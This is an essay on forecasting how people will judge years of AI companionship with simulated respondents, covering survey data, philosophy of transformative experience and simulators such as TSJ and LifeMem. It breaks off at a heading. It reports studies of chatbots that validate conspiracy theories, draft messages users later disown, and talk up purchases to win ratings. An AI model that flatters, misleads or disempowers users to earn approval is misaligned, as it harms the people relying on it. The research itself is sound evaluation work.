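# Simulating the long-term effects of unprecedented experiences such as years of AI companionship

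## What is being forecast, and why use simulated people to do it?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in the voice of an imagined person. Psychologists and market researchers already question these simulated people. Some AI researchers hope to use them for the harder task of predicting how real people will come to judge an experience that hardly anyone has yet lived through in full, such as years of companionship with a chatbot.

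Suppose a lonely 25-year-old starts talking every day in 2026 to an AI companion, a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support over repeated conversations. Its developer wants to know now what she will say about it in 2036. At 35 she may credit it with getting her through a difficult period, or she may think it took up evenings when she would otherwise have met people. To make a forecast, the developer writes a description of her, adds a decade of daily conversations, gives the text to a language model and asks it to answer as she would at 35. The language model, together with any memory and rules the developer adds, is a simulator, and the imagined 35-year-old is a simulated respondent.

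Her situation in 2026 is fairly ordinary. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them (33%) had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, cites survey data from Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds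 had tried a chatbot or companion.

The best recent figures for adults come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults online, and 36% of those under 30, used AI for social or emotional purposes. This definition is broad and includes anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves in the past six months. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% of these users said yes, but when given three descriptions to choose from, only 17% picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante" and 45% said it was just a tool.

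The use of AI companions is hard to count partly because people use general assistants as companions, as well as dedicated apps such as Replika. Linthicum (2026) treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category" in *AI Companions*, a Stanford University publication.

### Four different things to forecast

"Will the companion be good for her?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

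A forecast could cover four things. The first is how the AI behaves, including whether it flatters the user, whether it encourages her to see friends, and how it responds when she mentions suicide. The developer can study this now by running the system and reading transcripts. The second is how she feels on the day, which a thumbs-up button or a two-minute survey can capture. The third is how her life changes, in friendships, work, partners or her score on a loneliness questionnaire. These changes take years to appear, but someone else could record them. The fourth is what she thinks of the experience after living it for years, rather than what she expected or felt at the time. Only she can report this, and she can't do so until 2036.

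How people feel after talking to AI can differ from the effects they expect it to have on society. In the Elon survey, 77% of users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. Yet a majority of the same people predicted that AI would deepen isolation and loneliness in society. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This doesn't show that AI made them lonelier because, as Gallup's researchers pointed out, lonely people may be the ones who turn to AI, as with the 25-year-old, who was lonely before she started.

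The sharpest evidence of a split comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline. Some users also came back to say things like "it wasn't me" after sending a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had drafted.

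That is a later judgement of a sort, but the user made it within a single conversation. The method could detect regret only if the user returned to the same chat and expressed it. Sharma and colleagues note that people can lose themselves in a relationship and recognise it only years later, which a study of single transcripts cannot show.

Their data also suggest that users' later judgement can be unreliable. In roughly 50 cases, users took up elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some lost money or relationships by acting on them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. A person can be worse off and still content, at least for a while, and someone who has had an AI companion for ten years may judge it by standards it helped shape. Later judgement is therefore important evidence about whether an AI system served someone well, but a developer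 who forecast it perfectly would still want to know how the user's life had gone.

### How a language model comes to answer as a person

A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the developer runs the program over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities it assigns, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

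A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues documents. Given only a survey question, it may well produce another one, because questionnaires list one question after another. To simulate a respondent with a base model, a researcher writes the beginning of a document in which such a person would speak, perhaps an interview with a 35-year-old woman, and has the model continue from the point where she replies.

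Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies and use ratings from people or other models to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. A post-trained model follows instructions, so the researcher can tell it whom to play. The description of that person (age, history, traits) is called a persona. If the researcher builds the persona from one real person's data, the simulated respondent is called a digital twin of that person.

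In both cases the simulator draws its reply from a probability distribution that can be written as

P(answer | persona, question),

the probability of each possible answer given the text of the persona and the question. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Drawing a thousand times, or writing a thousand personas, gives something that resembles a survey. It is worth being clear about what the formula refers to, though. The probabilities describe which words tend to follow such a description in the text the model learned from, as post-training has since modified them. They describe people only so far as people of that kind have written about themselves, or others have written about them accurately.

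Simulated people can sometimes reproduce known differences between groups. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a guide for psychologists, describes an experiment in which Paweł Niszczota and colleagues told two OpenAI models to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in a personality test. GPT-4 reproduced the established differences between the two countries, while the older GPT-3.5 produced no meaningful pattern. However, psychologists had already measured and published the differences that GPT-4 reproduced, and GPT-3.5's failure shows how much the results can depend on the choice of model.

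Lin also advises researchers to compare base and post-trained models, because post-training can introduce its own biases. This comparison is especially important when forecasting people's later judgements. The human ratings used in post-training mostly record what people liked at the moment of reading, so a post-trained simulator has some of the same bias toward short-term approval that the forecast is supposed to correct.

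### Why alignment researchers want the later judgement

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. A standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the preference model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant to score well on those predictions. The results depend on when people give their opinions, which is nearly always straight away. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that existing methods of this kind consider only immediate preferences and ignore how those preferences may worsen over long periods. When Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They acknowledge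 that this could reflect a lasting human wish to defer as well as a flaw in the method.

If the 25-year-old rates each evening's conversation with her AI companion and the developer trains on her ratings, the system will get better at producing pleasant evenings. But nothing in this process measures how three thousand of those evenings affect her.

*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is an early attempt to use hindsight in training. It targets consulting chatbots that earn good ratings by making a purchase sound better than it is. In the proposed method, a real or simulated user buys an item on the chatbot's suggestion, and a model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the item has the features the buyer wanted. The evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, gives a rating only after seeing that outcome, so the chatbot no longer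 gains by raising false hopes.

A developer could in principle do the same with a companion by simulating the decade, asking the simulated 35-year-old about it, and training on her answer. But a decade of companionship is much harder to simulate than shopping. A simulation is plainly right or wrong about whether a product has a certain feature, whereas a woman's view of her twenties will depend on whom she meets, what she comes to want, and what the people around her think of such relationships by then. If the simulator gets those wrong, the developer trains the companion to please a woman who differs from the real user.

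### Trials, field studies and simulations

Researchers use simulated people because evidence from real people would come too late. Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compare three ways of gathering evidence about long-term chatbot use. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, or to none, and question them at intervals. In a field study, they use diaries or conversation logs to examine how people use chatbots in ordinary life. In a simulation, language models play the users. The table summarizes their comparison.

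| Source of evidence | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Random assignment isolates the effect of one behaviour, such as flattery; researchers can pair chat logs with validated questionnaires and choose the topics and the model | Participants drop out; people who know that someone is logging their chats behave differently; trials typically last weeks |
| Field studies | Behaviour is natural; the data span many tasks and kinds of people; researchers can track whole populations over time | They cannot establish causes; companies hold most of the data; users may disclose more than they agreed to share |
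| Simulations | Researchers can explore harmful courses of events without exposing anyone to them, study risks not yet visible in real life, and generate data in bulk | Long simulations drift into unrealistic scenarios; personas bring out stereotypes; risks absent from the training text cannot surface |

The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite ran for between three and twelve weeks. To run one for ten years, researchers would have to pay people to keep to a schedule of conversations, or to avoid companions, throughout their twenties, and many would drop out. The trial would also be ethically difficult, because if companions do lasting damage, researchers could measure it only by letting it happen to participants. Even a perfect trial started in 2026 would not produce its results until 2036, when the software it tested would be ten years old.

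Field studies can run longer and include far more people. But people who choose a companion differ from those who do not, as Gallup's loneliness figures illustrate, and ten years of logs would not remove the difference. The logs also stop when the user leaves, so they would not show that the woman who gave up her companion after four years later decided it had harmed her.

Simulation appeals mostly because it is the only one of the three that can give any answer about 2036 before 2036. So far, there is little else to recommend it. Mitchell and colleagues report that most current simulators cover only a few conversational sessions, and that keeping a persona consistent while its life changes naturally remains an unsolved problem. Researchers use the simulations they describe chiefly to test how a chatbot behaves towards an imagined vulnerable user, for example whether it feeds a delusion.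 For that purpose, the simulated person only has to be realistic enough to provoke the behaviour, and researchers can read the chatbot's actual replies. In a forecast of later judgement, however, the simulated person's opinion is itself the result, and researchers have no real behaviour to inspect alongside it.

### No outcome to check against

Forecasters normally improve by comparing their forecasts with what actually happened, known as the ground truth. For ten years with a present-day AI companion, no ground truth exists yet. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. The full tables of the Elon survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that, among adults who use AI socially, 17% had been interacting with AI of any kind for three years or more and 34% for less than one year. If two simulators disagree about what the 25-year-old will say at 35, no data set can show which is closer to the truth.

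The same shortage affects the simulators' training text. That text is meant to end at a set date, the model's knowledge cutoff, and Lin stresses that a model cannot reflect later shifts in attitude. Text from before 2026 includes a great deal about AI companions but very few accounts by people who have spent ten years with one. Adding "has talked to an AI companion every day for a decade" to a persona does not supply the missing experience. The model will only produce plausible text, in the same assured first person that it uses for a woman looking back on ten years of marriage, a subject on which its training text includes many first-hand accounts.

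## Can people themselves judge a life with AI before they have lived it?

A simulator learns about people from what they write, so its forecasts depend partly on how well people can foresee their own lives. If the 25-year-old could predict in 2026 how she would later judge ten years with an AI companion, the developer could just ask her. If she can't, most people whose expectations appear in the training text probably can't either.

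### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a first child in the way most of them try to, which is by imagining what it would be like. She starts from decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. It tells a person to choose the option with the highest expected value:

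expected value of an option = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability × value.

Rough probabilities and rough values are enough to weigh a choice, but Paul claims that for some experiences a person has no value to put into the calculation, not even a rough one.

Paul draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but until she leaves the room she doesn't know what it is like to see red. She also can't tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can learn what it is like only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Paul thinks that having a child is transformative in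 both ways for most people.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, break the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Some life decisions may lead to an epistemically transformative experience.
2. Before having such an experience, a person does not know what it would be like.
3. If she does not know what it would be like, she cannot rationally judge how good or bad it would be for her.
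4. If she cannot judge that, she cannot rationally choose between options that might lead to it.
5. So there are life decisions that she cannot make rationally.

Paul argues that special rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. A cautious person might pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would still have to know how bad each outcome is. Even if she did know, her judgment would be correct only by her current standards, which personal transformation may lead her to drop.

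Dougherty and colleagues argue that not knowing what an experience is like doesn't prevent someone from knowing its value. They imagine a fairground attraction, the Mystery Closet, that gives customers an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to expect that she would value it too. If reports are mixed, she can use the proportions. For example, if half of those who try durian fruit like it and half feel slightly sick, she should put her own chance of liking it at 50%. She can also watch how people behave, or reason from similar experiences, as a childless kindergarten teacher might when thinking about parenthood.

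Paul accepted the Mystery Closet example in correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, but replied that people often differ widely in how they value a transformative experience. She also thinks choosing by other people's ratings is inauthentic. According to *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) review of the debate, she allows one exception, when science can predict the value of an outcome very accurately, as with the long-term effects of heroin.

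Authenticity doesn't matter to a forecaster, so a developer who wants to know what the woman will think at 35 can use any evidence that helps predict it. Variation between people is still a problem, though, and the philosopher Sarah Moss has sharpened it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses to explain her view, half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one cannot take 50% as her own chance. Similarly, the 25-year-old would learn little from an average satisfaction score for all companion users if lonely users fare differently from the rest. The Mystery Closet example also works only because thousands of customers have come out and reported on it, and nobody has yet spent ten years with a present-day AI companion.

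### Do years with a companion meet both conditions?

People can easily learn what one conversation with a chatbot is like by trying it for an evening, but that may not show them what years of companionship would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that love also develops in small steps. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, yet someone looking back over decades may realise that she could never have imagined such closeness. Carel and Kidd (2020), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue more generally that transformation can build up over long periods.

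Heavy use of a companion plausibly meets the epistemic condition. The 25-year-old can try one for an evening, but that isn't enough to learn what it is like to have had the same artificial confidant through a bereavement, two changes of job and the end of a relationship. She is less ignorant than Mary, though, because she knows something about long friendships and about confiding in strangers online.

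The personal condition depends more on the user. To meet it, the companion would have to change what she wants, for instance by making her less willing to put up with friends' moods or less interested in finding a partner. Many users, such as those in the Elon University survey who called AI just a tool, may never change that much. So a decade with a companion probably meets both conditions for only some people, and a new user can't be sure whether she will be one of them.

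### How well do people predict their feelings?

Psychologists have tested the ability that Paul doubts, which they call affective forecasting. The basic method is to ask people how an event will make them feel, then ask how they feel once it has happened. According to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), people usually know which of two experiences will be more pleasant but are worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long. They most often overestimate both, an error known as the impact bias, but sometimes they underestimate their feelings. For example, heroin users who have just injected underestimate how much they will crave the drug once they are without it. An AI companion user who has just had a good conversation may likewise underestimate how hard it would be to stop.

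If Paul is right, people should be especially bad at predicting transformative experiences. Mathony and Messerli (2024), in *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting*, tested this by sorting 84 forecasting studies by whether the experience was transformative or ordinary. They measured errors with Hedges's g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Forecasts overshot by 0.705 for transformative experiences and 0.696 for ordinary ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.486) and was far below 0.24, which they had set as the smallest difference that would matter.

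People predicted transformative experiences no worse than ordinary ones, which counts against Paul's view that novelty creates a special problem, but they predicted both badly. Most of the transformative events that psychologists can study, such as illness or parenthood, are also ones that people have described for centuries, so participants could draw on what they had heard. People have much less to draw on when predicting a decade with an AI companion.

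Most of life's important effects also take longer than a typical experiment. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Stutzer and Odermatt (2017) used a panel survey to follow people who had recently married, separated, divorced, lost a spouse, lost a job or become disabled. At the first interview after the event, these people predicted their life satisfaction five years ahead, and the economists compared the predictions with what they reported five years later. Newlyweds systematically overestimated their later satisfaction, and people who had suffered a negative event systematically underestimated theirs, according to a summary by the science news service idw. This seems to be at least partly because people don't foresee that they will adapt.

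The same economists found a milder error among more than 800 future home owners in Germany, who predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how satisfied they would be in five years. Owning a home made them happier, but less than they had expected, the University of Basel reported. The newlyweds predicted wrongly even though they had already begun the experience, so a few months with a companion would not necessarily let the 25-year-old foresee the rest.

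Psychologists disagree about how large the errors are. In *Accuracy and artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suggested that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask the question. Someone asked how she will feel after an election may take the question to be about the election and predict strong feelings. If researchers later ask how she feels in general, she may be thinking about something else, so her forecast looks exaggerated. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis behind this claim had left out contrary studies, miscoded others and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues then reran the meta-analysis with the exclusions and recoding their critics recommended. They still found that forecasts were more accurate for feelings about the event itself, or for feelings immediately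 afterwards, than for general feelings after a delay.

This means that people may be better at predicting what they will think of an AI companion than how satisfied they will be with their lives. That is somewhat encouraging, since the first prediction is about their later judgement. But an election happens on a known date and voters know roughly what it involves, whereas a companion changes with every software update, and ten years of use may change the user's idea of what good company is.

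### Asking someone who has been there

If imagining is unreliable, the Mystery Closet suggests asking someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this with speed dates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes how 33 female students each spent five minutes with one of eight men. Before the date, some saw the man's photograph and a profile, which according to Time included his height, hometown and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and then saw the information the other group had received, so everyone began the date with the same information.

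The women who relied on a stranger's rating were about half as far off in their forecasts as the women who used the profile and photograph. The abstract gives a count of 25 participants, which presumably excludes the first woman to meet each of the eight men, because she supplied a rating and made no forecast. The same advantage appeared in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation. Yet both participants and independent judges believed that information about the event would be the better guide.

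These were short, mild experiences among students who probably had much in common, which matters for how well one person's reaction predicts another's. Suppose people's reactions to an experience vary around a shared average with variance σ². If a woman uses one randomly chosen person's reaction to forecast her own, her expected squared error is 2σ², because both reactions differ from the average. If she uses the average reaction of n people, the error falls to σ²(1 + 1/n). If she imagines the experience instead, the error is b² + s², where b is her systematic bias and s² is the variance of her random mistakes. Other people's reports predict better than imagination when people are alike enough, or imagination is poor enough, that σ²(1 + 1/n) is less than b² + s².

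σ² is probably large for AI companions, since young Australians and young Poles in Gallup's survey rated their AI friendships very differently. The 25-year-old would learn most from reports by people who share the traits that affect the outcome, but nobody is sure which traits matter.

A simulator therefore helps most when it passes on reports from people who have had the experience. For marriage or unemployment, a simulated respondent can serve the same role as the woman who has already been on the date. For ten years with a present-day AI companion, the simulator has to extrapolate from fiction, commentary and shorter experience, so its answer is closer to the guess from a profile and photograph.

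Developers risk the same misplaced confidence as the students. They may find a simulated diary full of convincing detail more persuasive than a bare rating from someone who actually used a companion for four years, even if the rating is better evidence. A sensible developer would put such real reports into the prompt and note what they don't cover.

### Whose judgement counts?

Suppose that at 35 the woman talks to her companion every evening and rarely sees anyone outside work. She prefers it this way and is content. At 25 she had hoped for a partner and a circle of friends, and would have found this life sad. She would therefore have given a different answer at 25 than at 35 about whether the companion has been good for her.

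One answer is to judge her life by the standards she had at 25. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. But people's earlier standards can rest on ignorance. Villiger cites the finding that people with serious conditions, from paraplegia to kidney failure, consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people do when they imagine having the same condition. It would be odd to tell the patients that the healthy people were right. Similarly, the woman may have discovered by 35 that she never much liked parties.

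Trusting only the later self has the opposite fault, because an AI companion could win her approval by changing her standards instead of improving her life. She might be content only because she has lost practice at making friends and given up on people.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to both selves. In its simplest form, his approach scores a life as

V = α·U(past self) + β·U(present self) + γ·U(future self),

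where each U is the value that self places on the life and the weights say how much each self counts. Paul objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it requires a common scale for comparing their values. For the woman with the companion, the choice of weights would also decide the answer, since her younger self scores the life low and her older self scores it high.

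A judgement made on reflection seems a better target. The woman would have to understand how her preference developed and have some recent, decent experience of human company to compare it with. She would also need to be free to leave the companion without losing her main source of support. If she still preferred the companion, it would be hard to argue that it had served her badly. Her contentment would count for much less if it lasted only as long as she avoided the comparison. This standard isn't neutral either, because spending a summer among people might change her again, and she would have to want to do it. It does at least leave the decision to her later self, while allowing her to revise her first answer.

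A developer could record her wishes at 25, ask her at 35 what she thinks, and ask again after such a comparison. A simulator should forecast those answers separately. It is likely to confuse them, because most of the text it learned from was written by people with roughly the standards she held in 2026. A simulated 35-year-old may express regret only because most people writing in 2026 would expect her to.

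### Staging the future with real people

Researchers can also simulate a future technology and observe how people respond to it. *The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes doing this systematically, by assigning participants to different versions of the simulated technology and measuring their attitudes and behaviour. The aim is to learn about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, which is usually when least is known about them.

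Rahwan and colleagues' own research on driverless cars is an example. Starting in 2016, they asked people how such a car should behave if it could not avoid a collision. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they wanted cars that put passengers first. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. They credit this work with informing policy recommendations and some legislation before anyone could buy a fully autonomous car.

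They acknowledge three reasons such experiments might mislead. Citing the research on affective forecasting, they note that participants may not behave as real users would. The technology may also turn out differently from the version in the experiment. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but nanotechnology then developed in another direction. Society may change too, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

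The main way to get more realistic reactions from participants is to leave less to their imagination. Written descriptions are the cheapest method, but people fill the gaps with whatever they remember from science fiction. Mock apps and virtual reality supply more of the setting. In "Wizard of Oz" studies, a hidden person plays a machine that engineers cannot yet build. In some of the more expensive simulations, volunteers live in a purpose-built habitat as if they were on Mars. Rahwan and colleagues also suggest measuring behaviour inside the simulation, so that participants don't have to leave their role to fill in a questionnaire. They acknowledge that elaborate staging may lead people to act out the experimenters' vision of the future.

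More realism can't show which technology will arrive or what society will be like by then, so they recommend studying technologies that are close to ready. These should be at level 4 or above on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, where at least a small prototype exists. Their effects should be moderate and appear quickly enough for an experiment to capture them. They think researchers could study whether people find it acceptable to select embryos for certain traits, but would struggle to study how stigma against the rejected traits develops over time.

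Millions of people already use AI companions, so the technology is ready to study, but waiting to learn how users judge it after ten years would take too long. A better laboratory probably wouldn't help, because transformative experiences are difficult to create on demand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science names psychedelic drugs as an exception and suggests that researchers may need to follow people over time to capture lasting changes.

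Staged experiments could still test the early steps that a simulated decade depends on. Researchers could give some volunteers a prototype companion that remembers everything they tell it and others a forgetful version, then see who turns down an invitation from a friend. They could use a simulator to predict the result beforehand. If its predictions for the first few weeks were wrong, a developer would have little reason to trust its predictions for year ten.

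## How does a simulator carry one person through months or years?

If a developer writes "ten years later" into the persona, the model has to make up the decade and the woman's opinion of it in one step. More careful simulators build a history piece by piece, so that early events can affect later ones. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) does this with a system called Theater-Stage-Judge (TSJ), which simulates children and young adults who talk to a companion every day for 30 days.

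### One day in Theater-Stage-Judge

Each trial starts with a persona that gives the user's background, beliefs, way of speaking and style of attachment. The persona probes one particular risk, such as a preschooler coming to believe that the companion is alive, and it has versions with high, moderate and low vulnerability. The AI under test has a role too. For children aged 3 to 6 it plays "Bobo", a child's companion, and for adults aged 19 to 29 it plays "Mingfei", a very humanlike one. The simulated user's state of mind is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for things like loneliness or separation anxiety, which start higher in more vulnerable users. Each day then runs as follows:

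1. A language model in the role of scriptwriter drafts three possible scenes from a library of templates. Some templates describe everyday events, while others tempt the companion into the risky behaviour.
2. The program picks one of the three scenes.
3. Another model turns the user's numbers into an inner monologue that never mentions the numbers.
4. A model playing the user reads the monologue, the scene and the three most relevant memories, then talks to the companion for up to seven turns.
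5. A further model summarises what was said, leaving out motives and feelings, and stores the summary as a memory.
6. A model in the role of director reads the conversation and decides how far each number should rise or fall.

Afterwards, GPT-4.1 scores the companion's replies from 0 (active deception or dangerous guidance) to 4 (a clear boundary with helpful explanation). If a day scores 0 or 1, GPT-4.1 also looks for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off those days' scores.

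The program gives each possible scene a counter that climbs at an average rate v, with some random noise, and picks the scene whose counter reaches a threshold first. Half the time, v = 0.5 + 1.5(e − r), where e is how strongly the scene appeals to the user's emotions and r is how strongly caution holds the user back. With e = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the average rate is 1.25, while with e = 0.4 and r = 0.6 it is 0.2. The other half of the time, the program draws v at random so that the user's impulses don't entirely determine what happens.

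The rule for updating the user's state is

new value = clip(old value + change, 0, 1), where the change is between −0.2 and +0.2.

"Clip" means that any result above 1 becomes 1 and any result below 0 becomes 0. Suppose a simulated four-year-old starts with a separation anxiety of 0.60, and Bobo keeps telling her how much it misses her. With invented changes, three days might go like this:

| Day | Value in the morning | Director's change | Value that night |
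|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | +0.20 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.15) |

Shen and colleagues set the limit of 0.2 to prevent implausibly sudden changes, but they don't derive it from observations of children. The limit still lets a child go from no separation anxiety to the maximum in five days. In a longer simulation, this kind of rule could determine the outcome by itself. If the director raised an adult's loneliness by an average of 0.005 a day, someone who started at 0.5 would reach the maximum after about 100 days and stay near it for the rest of the decade.

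### What the 30 days found

Shen and colleagues tested six models on 24 risks, covering six areas of concern in each of four age groups. They tested each model on each risk at three levels of vulnerability, for a total of 432 trials (6 × 24 × 3) and 12,960 simulated days.

GPT-5 had the highest overall safety score and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest. The companions did worst with adults aged 19 to 29, scoring about 2.64 out of 4, followed by children aged 3 to 6, at 2.91. They scored about 3.17 with each of the two age groups in between. Their two lowest scores of all were with young adults like the 25-year-old, averaging 1.92 on supporting the user's autonomy and 2.06 on encouraging ties with other people. A score of 2 means a vague or evasive reply.

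The age differences are hard to interpret, however, because different models played different age groups. GPT-4o played the youngest and oldest users, the two groups with the lowest scores, while Qwen-Max and Llama-4-Maverick played the groups in between. Some of the gap may come from how GPT-4o plays a user. The companion's role and the risks also changed with age.

On average, the companion models replied most safely to users with low vulnerability. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, and all six models did so on intimacy with adolescents. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a model's safeguards, while a teenager who gradually tests boundaries may not. Developers who test only with users in obvious crisis could miss these failures.

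Shen and colleagues mainly claim that short tests make companions look safer than they are. For each day, they calculated the share of trials in which the average score so far was at least as high as the score on day 1. By day 30 this share had fallen to 47% across the six models, ranging from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o. The share fell by only 1.39 percentage points after day 20, so they recommend simulating at least 20 days, or about 140 turns of conversation.

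But the share could fall in the same way even if the companions never got worse. Suppose a companion has an even chance of scoring 3 or 4 each day, regardless of its earlier scores. Half of its trials start with a 4, and in those the first 3 pulls the average below 4 for good. The other half start with a 3, and their average can never fall below that. The share therefore drops from 100% to almost exactly 50% within ten days.

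The levelling-off has a similar explanation. A single score can move the running average by up to two points on day 2, but by less than 0.2 on day 21, so the curve would tend to flatten anyway. The simulated users may also run out of new situations, or their numbers may reach the maximum or minimum allowed. The levelling-off around day 20 is therefore weak evidence of when a real child's relationship with a companion would settle down. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would test more directly whether the companions deteriorate.

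The scores also rate the AI's replies, the first of the four things a developer might want to forecast. The simulated user is never asked, at 35 or any other age, what she thinks of the experience. Her state of mind changes only as the director model predicts it would, and the paper makes no comparison with real children. Its main check is on the scoring. Three experts scored 100 episodes, and GPT-4.1's agreement with their consensus was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4.1 could score Bobo's replies accurately even if no real child would say what the simulated child said.

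Shen and colleagues describe TSJ as a way to probe safety, and it makes more sense for that purpose than for prediction. A developer who sees a companion fail to encourage outside friendships can start fixing that now, but the result doesn't show that a real user would be lonelier in 2036.

Making the simulated mind more elaborate might help, but it wouldn't remove this problem. TSJ's director adjusts each basic variable separately, whereas *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of psychological factors that affect one another. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about a struggle, which leaves him more isolated and then more anxious. *SimAI* drew on 516 published psychotherapy cases to build these networks, and 30 mental health professionals and trainees rated its simulated patients as more authentic than those of rival systems. But the raters were judging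 an interview, so a patient they found convincing could still develop in the wrong direction over a year.

### Using the events of a real life

A different approach is to use events from a real person's life. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system called LifeMem from Understanding Society, a British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. They made a simulated respondent, or digital twin, for each of 100 people who had taken part in all 15 survey waves they used. After every wave, they updated each twin with what the real person had reported.

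LifeMem stores a person's history in two ways. The first is a list of dated events, which the program makes by turning survey answers into short statements. When the twin has to answer a question, the program ranks each event by

relevance to the question × exp(−0.105 × number of waves ago)

and puts the top five into the prompt. An event loses about 10% of its weight with each wave, so one from ten waves ago counts for about a third as much as an equally relevant one from the current wave. The program never deletes old events, and a divorce long ago can still outrank last year's change of job if the question is about marriage.

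The second is an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the language model's output for one person and leaves the model itself unchanged. After each wave, LifeMem trains the adapter on the new events and a few randomly chosen old ones, so that the new training doesn't erase the earlier years. All 100 adapters start out identical and diverge as the lives they represent do. Wang and colleagues found that the twins' answers matched the panel's better than those of respondents with a fixed profile did.

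In TSJ, a language model generates the events, and the designers' rules limit how fast a user can change. LifeMem uses events that really happened, so the model only has to infer how they affect the person's opinions. The record of those events is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues point out that surveys miss events their questions don't cover, and often miss how long something lasted or how the person understood it. A survey could record that the 25-year-old moved in with a partner but not that she kept talking to her AI companion in secret.

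LifeMem also doesn't give a developer an early forecast, because a twin already has the events from a wave when it answers that wave's questions. Nobody knows what will happen to the 25-year-old from 2027 to 2036, so a developer would have to invent the events, as TSJ does, or add them as they happen and lose the early forecast. The developer could instead draw possible futures from the recorded lives of similar people. That would give realistic rates of job loss, marriage and bereavement, but those people didn't have a companion, which might have changed the rates.

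### What goes wrong as simulated time lengthens

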